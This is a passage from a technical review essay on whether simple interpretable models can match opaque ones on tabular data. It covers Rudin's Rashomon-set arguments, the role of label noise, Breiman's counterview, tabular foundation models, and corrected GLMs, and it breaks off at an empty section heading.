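Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for tabular data with meaningful features, so many different models predict about equally well that at least one is probably simple. If so, the modeller's task is to search for that model, and this does not require finding out which wrong assumption the opaque model may be compensating for.

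### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to the common practice in courts and hospitals of using an opaque model and fitting a second, simpler model to "explain" its predictions. The second model cannot agree with the first on every case, because then it could replace the first. If it agrees on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

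Even if a simple model's predictions closely match an opaque model's, the two may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, so an approximation may use race even if COMPAS does not.

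Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, 73% of the COMPAS forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) contain at least one error.

Rudin rejects the usual defense of opaque models, that they are needed for accuracy, as a myth for structured data with meaningful features. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues made it one of their five principles that nobody should assume interpretability reduces accuracy. In stating that principle, they concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy to some extent, especially in extremely small models.

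Rudin and colleagues let the meaning of "interpretable" vary by field, which makes it harder to test the claim that an accurate simple model usually exists. A modeller whose ten-term model falls short can allow twenty terms and still call the result interpretable. The claim is definite only once someone sets a limit on the model's size or form.

### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He also believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that these two beliefs conflict, because a large collection of good models should include simple ones.

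Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, a paper later retitled *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, made the idea precise. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ the error of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest such error. For a margin $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

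The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

In a small example of how the set behaves, a lender knows whether each borrower has missed a payment before and whether their income is low. The four combinations are equally common. Borrowers with neither problem never default, 35% of those with exactly one problem do, and those with both always do. There are 16 ways to predict "default" or "repay" for the four groups, and the table gives the best four. The last column shows the results with a random quarter of the recorded outcomes reversed.

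| Predict default if the borrower has | Questions needed | Error, original records | Error, a quarter reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| both problems | 2 | 17.5% | 33.75% |
| a missed payment | 1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| a low income | 1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| at least one problem | 2 | 32.5% | 41.25% |

With a margin of five percentage points, the Rashomon set for the original records contains only the most accurate rule, which uses two questions, and the Rashomon ratio is 1/16. After the reversals, the set contains three rules, including both one-question rules, and the ratio is 3/16.

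### When a large set contains a simple model

Semenova, Rudin and Parr first treat the simple models as if they were a random sample of the complex class. If a share $r$ of the complex class is good, a random sample of $m$ models contains at least one good one with probability of about

$$1 - (1 - r)^m$$

With $r = 1\%$, about 460 models are enough for a 99% probability. The paper's figure is 526 out of a class of 100,000, because its guarantee also allows for an unlucky draw of training data. If only 0.1% of the class is good, the figure rises to 5,156.

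Simple models are not a random sample, as the paper acknowledges, and they could all lie in a region where every model is bad. The main theorem therefore replaces random sampling with two conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss by at most $K$ times as much. The simple class must also cover the good part of the complex class, meaning that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of radius $\delta$, each centred on a complex model. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of such balls that fit inside it.

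The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the covering condition. If a simple model lies within $\delta$ of the best complex one, smoothness alone limits its extra error to $K\delta$, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever $K\delta \le \theta$, regardless of the set's size. A larger set contains more simple models. But if the simple class has a wrong link function or lacks an important interaction, it may contain no model close to a good one, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists. Semenova, Rudin and Parr say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

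They looked for indirect evidence in 38 public classification datasets. On each, they trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data. Wherever the ratio was large, all five methods had training accuracies within about five percentage points of each other, and the models did almost as well on new data. But the methods sometimes also performed alike where the ratio was small. The practical advice is to run several standard methods first. If they all score about the same, it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

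The ratio's absolute size is a poor guide to how rare good models are. A "large" ratio in these experiments was about $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ per cent, largely because of how the ratio counts trees. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and only one in $2^{128}$ ways of labelling them, or about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ per cent, gives every leaf the right class for its training cases. A ratio of $10^{-37}$ per cent therefore suggests that about a third of the trees with correctly labelled leaves were good enough.

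### Why noise favours simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason why so many real datasets have large Rashomon sets. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again, for example, depends partly on events nobody can record in advance, such as finding a job. This randomness makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Complex models then do much worse on new data than on the training data. The analyst notices this in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out data) and switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share performs nearly as well as the best one. Some of these may be simpler still.

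The lending example shows two separate effects of noise. If someone reverses each outcome with probability $\rho$, a rule with error $e$ has a new expected error of

$$e' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

because each reversal turns a correct prediction into a wrong one or the other way round. With $\rho = 0.25$, every difference between two rules shrinks by half. The missed-payment rule was 7.5 points worse than the two-question rule and is now 3.75 points worse, even with unlimited data.

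The smaller difference is also harder to detect. The lender needs about 175 borrowers with the original records, and about 700 after the reversals, for the gap between those two rules to be twice its standard error. A lender with 300 borrowers could easily choose the wrong rule, and a more flexible class would contain many more wrong rules to choose from.

The experiments in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* are consistent with this account. As the researchers reversed more labels in four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees and boosted ensembles with fewer trees. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the model class became more complex. The researchers also reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 repetitions at each noise level, and found that the average number of good sparse trees of depth four rose with noise. Datasets that were hard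 to predict from the start, such as the COMPAS records, also had more good trees than datasets that were easy to predict. These noise levels are realistic, since the paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that even if a complex process generated the data, noisy labels would force the analyst to use a simpler model class to avoid overfitting. This constraint weakens as the dataset grows, because more cases reduce estimation error. An analyst with ten million noisy records can fit a complex model that would overfit on ten thousand.

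The gap's halving also depends on measuring loss by counting wrong classifications. With squared error, random noise in the outcome adds the same amount to every model's expected loss, so the differences between models stay the same. Semenova, Chen and colleagues say that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, and that it is not yet clear how to extend their results to some other measures of loss.

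### Accuracy gained by understanding the model

Rudin also argues that, while benchmarks compare models on a fixed dataset, analysts on a real project can repair the data, and they find more to repair if they understand the model.

The main example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and cable records going back to the late nineteenth century. According to Rudin's 2018 paper, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. But engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and discard false assumptions about how the data arose. Rudin describes the resulting improvement only as significant, but says the most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models built this way.

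This is good evidence for using a readable model during development, but weaker evidence about the final model, because anyone can train an opaque model on the cleaned data too. It also brings Rudin closer to the compensation view than the theory suggests, since finding and removing false assumptions is what its proponents recommend.

Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and replied to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His additive model, which he called the Fat Scorecard, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

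*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) provides less favourable evidence from medicine. It tests a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that settles 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules. Its accuracy was 0.014 below that of XGBoost, but its decisions cost 9.1% more on average, by the study's own measure of cost. Nearly all of the extra cost came from cases that only one of the system's interpretable models could certify. In the larger group of cases, where two models certified the decision, the rules added essentially no cost, so simple rules were sufficient there.

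### The difficulty of finding the model

Proving that a good simple model exists does not identify that model. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With 20 yes/no features, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth four. Breiman's tree-building method, CART, chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier splits. Rudin argues that Breiman gave trees a "B" for prediction because he mistook the trees CART could find for the best possible trees.

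*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), from Rudin's group, presents a faster search that finds nearly all the good trees. The user sets a limit on each tree's errors plus a penalty for each leaf. Before exploring a split, the algorithm completes the tree on both sides with a quick approximate method, and it drops the split if the result exceeds the limit. The time per tree found grows polynomially with the number of features and the depth, while earlier methods could take exponential time per tree. In tests the algorithm regularly recovered almost the whole Rashomon set, using far less time and memory than earlier methods.

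This makes the search practical for many datasets, but the set it returns is defined relative to the best sparse tree. If a boosted ensemble beats that tree by ten points, every tree in the set is still about ten points behind. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) shows how a strict size limit can reduce accuracy. Its compact model used 14 to 28 times fewer components than an explainable boosting machine (EBM), XGBoost or LightGBM and closed much of the accuracy gap. The EBM was still significantly more accurate, while the tree ensembles' slight lead was not statistically significant. Since the EBM is interpretable in the decomposable sense, this result supports Rudin's distinction between accuracy lost to sparsity and accuracy lost to interpretability.

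Having many good models also makes it hard to choose one. After the reversals in the lending example, the missed-payment rule and the low-income rule have the same error but give opposite decisions for every borrower with exactly one problem, and these borrowers are half of the total. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this arbitrariness in predictions of reoffending. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) offers partial reassurance by proving that the set is stable. Changing $K$ of $n$ cases moves any model's error rate by at most $K/n$, so every model in the set stays in it if the margin grows by $2K/n$. An auditor who repeats the analysis on slightly different data will find much the same candidates, but will still need a reason other than accuracy to choose one.

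### Clean data, images and text

Rudin concedes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise. If a picture shows a chair, its correct label is always "chair", and a model that captures more detail can keep improving. The noise experiments also suggest this, since the datasets with the lowest error had the fewest good trees. Clean datasets can still have simple rules, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr found some whose classes a single yes/no question could separate. But that simplicity comes from the problem itself, so the noise argument doesn't explain it.

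Images and text are also harder cases for this view, because a single pixel or word means little on its own. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examined pools of neural networks whose training differed only in random details, such as their starting weights. For images of handwritten digits and clothing, every network in the pool was in the Rashomon set, even at small margins. Since the pools contained only neural networks, the number of good models isn't evidence that a model a person could check by hand would do as well.

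Rudin and colleagues reply that interpretability means something different for such data. A classifier that used only five pixels would be sparse, but that would not help anyone understand it. They recommend neural networks that compare an image with known cases or keep different concepts in separate parts of the network. They say these networks match opaque ones even on the hardest image benchmarks.

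Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended this approach to text with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Just before the output, they inserted a layer that represents the text as a sum of contributions from concepts in a library of more than 33,000, plus a remainder for whatever the named concepts miss. Each output score is then exactly the sum of these contributions. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, models with this layer performed slightly worse than models without it, by a constant amount. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

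These results weaken the belief that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow, but they do not show that a simple model exists for language. A person can read which concepts contributed to a word, but billions of parameters that nobody can follow still determine how strongly each concept is active. Rudin claims that a short model can replace the opaque one for tabular data. For images and text, the claim is only that designers can make part of a large model readable with little loss of performance.

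### Where the two explanations disagree

The compensation view predicts that a simple model will catch up once someone corrects its wrong assumptions, while Rudin's view predicts a small gap on noisy data even without that correction. The missed-payment rule illustrates Rudin's prediction. It ignores income, so it is still misspecified after the reversals, yet its disadvantage falls by half. Someone who saw only the noisy records might conclude that the rule's assumptions were nearly right.

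However, noise does not always let a simple model match a complex one. In the artificial lion data of Panton and colleagues, random Poisson variation accounts for more than 40% of the squared error of stumps, but trees of depth three still predict much better. The covering condition fails because no model without interactions approximates the true pattern well. Only a different kind of simple model, such as a sum of three short formulas, could predict as well as the deeper trees.

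The simple models Rudin recommends already avoid some of the worst assumptions. She calls linear models too simple and says that no criminal justice or healthcare model should make risk rise in a straight line with age. She recommends carefully optimised trees and generalized additive models, in which the curve for age can fall and then level off. If one of these models outperforms plain logistic regression, the result therefore fits both views. To tell the views apart, an experiment would have to vary the noise while keeping the wrong assumption, then correct the assumption while keeping the noise constant.

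## The view that opaque models capture structure simple models miss

The most direct explanation for the accuracy gap is that the relationships in the data are complicated, and any model short enough to read leaves part of them out. If so, better modelling could narrow the gap but not close it. Breiman (2001) makes the classic argument for this view in *Statistical Modeling*.

### Breiman's argument

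Breiman describes nature as a black box that turns features into outcomes through a complex and at least partly unknowable process. He complains that most statisticians assume a formula such as a linear regression produced the data, then estimate its coefficients. Their conclusions describe the formula, which may be a poor imitation of nature. He would judge a model by how well it predicts new cases, regardless of how it works inside.

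Breiman's years as a consultant shaped this view. In the 1970s he worked on predicting the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather measurements. The team ran large linear regressions, kept the useful measurements, added their squares and interactions, and selected again. Even with these terms, the final model raised too many false alarms, and the project failed. Breiman never got the chance to try a modern opaque model on the same data.

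He also doubts that modellers can find the mistakes they need to correct. In a simulated problem with seven features, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. William Cleveland, a pioneer of checking models by plotting their errors, admitted at a 1993 seminar that such plots could not reveal a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. Comparing a formula with an opaque model on new cases is a more sensitive check, which can show that the formula is missing something but not what it is missing.

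Breiman supports his claim that accuracy generally requires complexity by comparing single trees with random forests. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random resample of the data, chooses each split from a random subset of the features, and casts one vote. The forests had lower error rates on all ten datasets. The error fell from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits and from 12.4% to 3.4% on letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. The gap was largest where there was probably least noise, since the correct digit or letter is rarely in doubt, while many unrecorded factors affect who has diabetes. Part of each gap may exist because CART, the method that built the single trees, is imperfect.

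His main medical example supports the argument less well than it seems. Of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 died, so predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. With all 19 features, logistic regression had an error of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%. The forest also showed that two closely correlated features, 12 and 17, each carried nearly all the useful information. With feature 12 alone, logistic regression had an error of 15.7% and a forest 14.3%. The gap between the two methods fell from 5.1 points to 1.4, a difference of about two patients. Much of the regression's original disadvantage was estimation error from features it did not need.

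The example shows that an accurate opaque model can improve a simple one. The regression's own coefficients pointed to features 7 and 11, but a regression on those two had an error of 22.9%, higher than the error from predicting survival for everyone. Without the forest, an analyst could easily have published the wrong pair.

### When restricting the model costs accuracy

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability trade off when no accurate model is interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy. The set of accurate models is essentially the Rashomon set, and Breiman and Rudin disagree about whether it usually contains an interpretable model.

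Dziugaite and colleagues analyse the price for a learner that picks the model with the fewest errors on its training data. Let $f^*$ be the best model in the full family and $f_I^*$ the best interpretable one, and let $\hat{f}$ and $\hat{f}_I$ be the models that the learner actually picks from each. The cost of requiring interpretability is

$$R(\hat{f}_I) - R(\hat{f}) = \underbrace{R(f_I^*) - R(f^*)}_{\text{added approximation error}} + \underbrace{(E_I - E)}_{\text{change in estimation error}}$$

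where $E_I$ and $E$ are the two estimation errors. As with any smaller family of models, the first term is never negative and the second usually is.

Requiring a model to be interpretable does not change accuracy if the interpretable family contains a model as accurate as the best opaque one and there is enough data to find either. Accuracy also stays the same if the requirement reduces error from overfitting by exactly as much as it adds approximation error.

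The gemstone prices show how the balance depends on data and noise. Suppose that real sale prices scatter around the list with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ dollars, and that an analyst has $n$ stones, equally divided among the four types. An additive formula without an interaction misses every list price by 50 dollars, which adds $50^2 = 2500$ to its expected squared error. Including the interaction removes this error but requires estimating one more number, which adds $\sigma^2/n$. The simpler formula is therefore worse only if

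$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{2500}$$

With a scatter of 500 dollars, the simpler formula is better until the analyst has 100 stones. Reducing the scatter to 100 dollars lowers that threshold to four stones.

Low noise can also help the opaque family by lowering the limit on its estimation error. Standard guarantees limit this error to roughly $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases and $C$ is the family's capacity, a measure of how many patterns it can fit. If the best model in the family makes almost no errors, the limit can fall to roughly $C/m$. Suppose an opaque family has a capacity of 1,000 and can fit the truth almost perfectly, while an interpretable family has a capacity of 10 and cannot. Ignoring constants, both limits are 0.01 at 100,000 cases. At a million cases, the opaque family's limit is 0.001 and the interpretable family's is 0.003, so the simpler family may have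 lost even its advantage in estimation error.

A readable model can also be just as accurate as an opaque one but much harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts "yes" if a case meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms, no efficient method can always learn an accurate rule in this form. The same rule can be rewritten as a long series of "A or B or C" statements that must all be true, and it is easy to learn in that form. But with 20 yes/no features there are up to 64,000 such statements, so the learned version may be hard to read, and guaranteeing its accuracy requires more data.

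### What tree ensembles exploit in tables

Tables often contain irregular relationships, joint effects of several features, and features irrelevant to the outcome. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested two of these properties to find out why ensembles of trees beat neural networks on tables. Their comparison is now mainly of historical interest because a new kind of neural network has since overtaken boosted trees on the main benchmarks, as Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2*.

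The comparison used 45 datasets with at least about 3,000 rows each, and the main experiments limited training to 10,000 rows. For every method and dataset, the researchers tried about 400 combinations of settings. The tree ensembles came out ahead however much tuning they allowed. They then altered the data to see what would change the gap:

- Smoothing the outcomes in the training data greatly reduced the accuracy of the tree ensembles but barely affected the neural networks. The networks had apparently not learned the irregular patterns that the smoothing removed.
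- Adding random, irrelevant features widened the gap, and removing the least useful features narrowed it. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when up to half of the features were missing.
- Rotating the data, so that each new column was a mixture of the old ones, put the neural networks ahead. Trees ask about one column at a time, which works well only if individual columns mean something.

These results explain the advantage of trees over the neural networks of 2022, but they are less informative about interpretable models. An explainable boosting machine also works with the original columns, and its curves can capture an irregularity in a single feature, such as a benefit that stops at a certain income. The experiment smoothed across all the features at once, so it cannot show whether the lost patterns involved one feature or several.

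The choice of datasets also favoured complex models. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded a dataset as too easy if an untuned linear or logistic regression scored within 5% of both a neural network and a boosted ensemble. They reasoned that such a score might already be near the best achievable. This rule is sensible for comparing trees with neural networks, but it removes datasets on which simple models do well, so the benchmark cannot show how often simple models fall short.

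Joint effects of three or more features are the hardest structure for readable models to capture. In the extreme case, the features are three fair coin flips and the outcome is 1 if the number of heads is odd. Knowing any two coins reveals nothing about the outcome. A logistic regression with every pairwise term still gives each case a 50% chance, while a tree of depth three can predict every case correctly. Even tree ensembles may struggle to learn this rule, because no first split reduces the error. Real joint effects are probably milder, and Gelman's arithmetic implies that a model needs a very large number of rows to learn weak ones.

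### How tabular foundation models work

The neural networks that now lead the benchmarks work differently from those Grinsztajn and colleagues tested. They are tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on millions of artificial tables so that they can make predictions from new tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model with 220 million parameters, released in September 2026, that accepts up to a million training rows.

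Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on the previous version, describes the artificial tables in more detail. For each table, a program picks how many rows and columns it has and draws a random network of variables in which some depend on others. The program chooses a random function for each dependence, adds noise and calculates the values. Finally, it makes one variable the outcome and some of the others the features. During pretraining, the model receives a table with some outcomes missing and predicts them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors.

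When a user supplies a real table, the weights no longer change. The training rows, with their known outcomes, go into the network together with the rows to predict. The network first summarises each column, then compresses each row into a single list of numbers, and then compares the new rows with the training rows. For a yes/no outcome, the last step in TabPFN-3 amounts to

$$p = \alpha_1 y_1 + \alpha_2 y_2 + \dots + \alpha_n y_n$$

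where $y_i$ is 1 if training row $i$ had the outcome "yes" and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rows that the network represents as similar to the new case. The full model averages several such votes.

Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, sets out what this training aims at. The artificial tables define a prior $\Pi$, a distribution over possible rules that specifies how common each kind of rule is. The ideal prediction for a case $x$, given training data $D$, is

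$$\pi(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x)\, d\Pi(p\mid D)$$

This is an average over all the rules $p$ in the prior, weighted by how common each rule is and how well it fits the data.

Suppose the gemstone list lacks a price for large blue stones. Adding the effects of size and color gives 400 dollars, multiplying them gives 600, and both rules fit the other three prices exactly. If three-quarters of the artificial tables that fit those prices equally well follow the multiplying rule and the rest follow the adding rule, the best prediction under squared error is $0.75 \cdot 600 + 0.25 \cdot 400 = 550$ dollars. Once some large blue stones have sold for about 600 dollars, the adding rule stops affecting the prediction, without the user having to choose a link function.

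### Where their advantage comes from

In the gemstone example, the foundation model is more accurate because it starts from better assumptions, which reduce estimation error when there is little data. It doesn't find any complicated structure, and it differs from a deep tree ensemble that uses interactions to make up for a wrong link. The true rule may be very simple, and a person who guessed its form would then predict at least as well. A foundation model's better accuracy on a table is therefore weak evidence that the table requires an opaque model.

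Several findings support this explanation for small tables. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of methods on 21 lending datasets and found that foundation models gained most when there were few cases or few defaults. Prior Labs can convert TabPFN-3's predictions for a particular dataset into an ordinary tree ensemble that keeps most of the accuracy. A tree ensemble can thus express most of what the foundation model has learned, even if training the trees directly on the same rows does not produce the same result. Jia and colleagues similarly use foundation models to choose interaction terms for generalized additive models.

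The quality of the assumptions also matters. In *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection* (2026), further training on artificial data from linear regressions substantially improved a network's accuracy on such data. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that a prior that differs from the real process can systematically distort predictions. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-2.5 handled rapidly oscillating relationships poorly, and improved TabPFN-3 by generating better training examples of them. This resembles correcting a misspecified model, except that the correction is made to the training data.

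A bad prior can leave an error even with unlimited data. Nagler proves that, under certain conditions, the ideal prediction converges to the rule in the prior that is closest to the truth, which may still be inaccurate. A real network only approximates this ideal. Its random error disappears if each training row has less and less influence as the table grows, which the 2023 architecture ensured. Its bias disappears only if predictions rely increasingly on rows close to the new case, which that architecture did not ensure.

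A lead that comes from lower estimation error should shrink as a table grows, and the evidence on this is mixed. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on four datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows, and it beat boosted trees at every size. But on another benchmark, Prior Labs found that well-tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on the largest tables. TabPFN-3's lead at a million rows could mean that it captures structure the boosted trees miss. The lead could also still come from lower estimation error, since even a million rows are few for estimating high-order interactions.

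Studies of the models' inner workings support a role for prior assumptions but do not settle the question. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that the older TabPFNv2 behaves as if it took a vote among similar training rows. Giving every row an equal vote at one late layer cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it compared a new case with the average of each class. That simple rule, applied to the network's final representation, had an accuracy of 0.854, against 0.864 for the full model. The two networks perform about equally well by different methods, and neither method is a formula whose interactions an analyst could count.

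Biloš and colleagues also stretched the features with smooth, increasing functions. This reduced the accuracy of a newly trained neural network about twice as much as that of the foundation models, which suggests that pretraining had already covered such distortions. The test concerns curvature rather than the link function, because it changed only the features, not the outcomes. The researchers did not vary the artificial tables, so they could not separate the effect of the prior from that of the architecture. TabPFN-3.5 has some of the same protection built in, because it encodes each value's rank within its column as well as the value itself, and taking the logarithm of a column does not change the ranks.

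*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) looked for the coefficients of simple formulas inside the TabPFN network. A linear readout that recovered them within one table failed on other tables. The network therefore seems to represent useful intermediate results but not to store coefficients in a fixed place the way a regression program does.

### What this view predicts

If opaque models win by capturing complicated structure, they should still be clearly more accurate than a simple model after the standard corrections of choosing the best link, fitting a curve for each feature and adding the important pairwise terms. On the compensation view, these corrections should usually close the gap, but not for every kind of mistake. In Panton and colleagues' artificial data with eight coins, trees of depth five were much more accurate than trees of depth two, although three short formulas had generated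 the outcomes. A remaining gap therefore shows that the pairwise model is missing something, but another readable model might still capture it.

The gap should also grow with the amount of data, because more rows reduce the opaque model's estimation error but not the simple model's approximation error. A wrong link function can also make the gap grow, so growth is informative only after the simple model's assumptions have been corrected. It can then help show whether the opaque model captures structure the simple model misses or just has better prior assumptions, whose benefit should fade as rows accumulate.

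Low noise should also widen the gap between opaque and interpretable models, and Rudin agrees. When data are few and noisy, an interpretable model can, on this view, match or even beat an opaque one, because its lower estimation error can outweigh the structure it misses. Equal scores on a few hundred patients are therefore weak evidence against this view.

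## Whether correcting the assumptions recovers the lost accuracy

If opaque models gain accuracy by making up for wrong assumptions, a simple model with corrected assumptions should recover most of that gain. Panton and colleagues built two corrections, one for composite responses and one for mixed populations. Other researchers use a trained opaque model to find what a simple model is missing.

### Adding up several simple formulas

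The correction for composite responses is called multiresp, for "multiple response modelling". It predicts a count as the sum of $S$ log-linked formulas:

$$\lambda = \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_S, \qquad \lambda_s = \exp(\beta_{0s} + \beta_{1s}x_1 + \dots + \beta_{ps}x_p)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the expected total and $\lambda_s$ is the part that component $s$ contributes. With $S = 3$, the zoo would get one formula each for bites, scratches and headbutts. The analyst doesn't have to know in advance what the components are, and tries several values of $S$ and keeps the one that predicts best.

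Training adjusts the coefficients step by step to make the observed counts more probable. For a row with count $y$, the slope of the Poisson log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \beta_{js}} = (y - \lambda)\,\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda}\,x_j$$

The first factor is the error in the total, and the second is the component's share of the prediction. Suppose the model expects 10 injuries from a lion, of which 7 come from the first component, 2 from the second and 1 from the third. If the lion inflicts 15, the components receive corrections of 3.5, 1 and 0.5. Each component is therefore fitted mainly to the rows where it already contributes most. The components must start from different coefficients, since identical ones would receive identical corrections and stay identical. Unlike an ordinary Poisson GLM, a sum of components may have several local optima, so the result can depend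 on the starting point.

On the artificial coin data, Panton and colleagues report these MAEs:

| Model | Four coins | Eight coins |
|---|---|---|
| Multiresp, $S=1$ (an ordinary GLM) | 2.9370 | 11.672 |
| Multiresp, $S=2$ | 2.4667 | 7.987 |
| Multiresp, $S=3$ | 2.0207 | 2.744 |
| Best boosted trees | 2.0208 | 2.769 |

With the right number of components $S$, multiresp matches the trees on four coins and beats them by about 1% on eight. A small advantage on eight coins is plausible because multiresp has only 27 coefficients to estimate, compared with 256 in a GLM with every interaction. With two components instead of three, multiresp recovers only about half of the lost accuracy on four coins and 41% on eight.

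### Fitting one formula per hidden group

For mixed populations, the correction is a mixed GLM, with a separate set of coefficients for each hidden group. If group A makes up a share $f$ of the population, the probability of a count $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = f\,\frac{\lambda_A^{y} e^{-\lambda_A}}{y!} + (1-f)\,\frac{\lambda_B^{y} e^{-\lambda_B}}{y!}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are log-linked formulas of the same features. The slope for a coefficient of group A is

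$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \beta_{jA}} = r_A\,(y - \lambda_A)\,x_j$$

where $r_A$ is the probability that the row belongs to group A, given its features and its count. Suppose a quarter of the animals are lions, and the current formulas expect 8 injuries from this animal if it is a lion and 2 if it is a tiger. If it inflicted 6, the probability that it is a lion is 77%, and the row influences the lion formula more than the tiger formula. For a new animal there is no count to help, so the best estimate of the average is $f\lambda_A + (1-f)\lambda_B$.

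Panton and colleagues recommend choosing $f$ by search rather than by gradient descent. In their data the true share was 0.25.

| Model | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed GLM, $f = 0.05$ | 1.355 | 2.559 |
| Mixed GLM, $f = 0.15$ | 1.379 | 2.489 |
| Mixed GLM, $f = 0.25$ | 1.416 | 2.462 |
| Mixed GLM, $f = 0.35$ | 1.515 | 2.680 |
| Mixed GLM, $f = 0.45$ | 1.539 | 2.705 |
| Boosted stumps | 1.463 | 2.632 |
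| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 1.418 | 2.466 |

At the true share, the mixed GLM and the trees are practically equal, and both are close to the limit for models without a species column. The search finds this share by minimizing RMSE, but minimizing MAE gives 0.05, probably because absolute error favors predictions near the median and a small $f$ keeps the minority's occasional high counts from raising the predictions. A poorly chosen $f$ can also be worse than no correction, since at $f = 0.35$ the mixed GLM has a higher RMSE than stumps.

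These experiments show that the fitting methods work and that a short formula can replace deep trees when the formula is right. They cannot show how often it is right, because the artificial data had exactly the form each correction assumes, including the log link, Poisson scatter and straight-line effects. Panton and colleagues offer no new model for missing features. They considered predicting the hidden features from the visible ones but rejected the idea as impractical and hard to interpret.

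### The missing test on real data

The preprint contains no results on real data, although its abstract mentions "results from experiments on a battery of datasets". Its section on real-data validation is one unfinished sentence, which stops where a dataset's name should follow. Leech concedes in an online summary of Panton and colleagues' work that the fixes "did not work that well" on randomly selected real data, but gives no error figures and does not name the datasets.

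That concession is the most direct evidence on whether the two corrections help in practice, and it is negative but hard to interpret. A correction for composite responses can help only if the response is composite, and a random dataset may have a different problem or none. Multiresp and the mixed GLM also assume linear effects, as an ordinary GLM does, so they could fail on a composite outcome just because a predictor such as age has a curved effect.

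A better test would use records where the components are known. An insurer that records theft and accident claims separately could add them together, hide the types, and check whether multiresp predicts the total as well as boosted trees do. If multiresp also recovered the two types, that would support the composite description. Without such a test, the claim that these corrections can replace deep trees rests on artificial data.

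### Copying the shape of each effect

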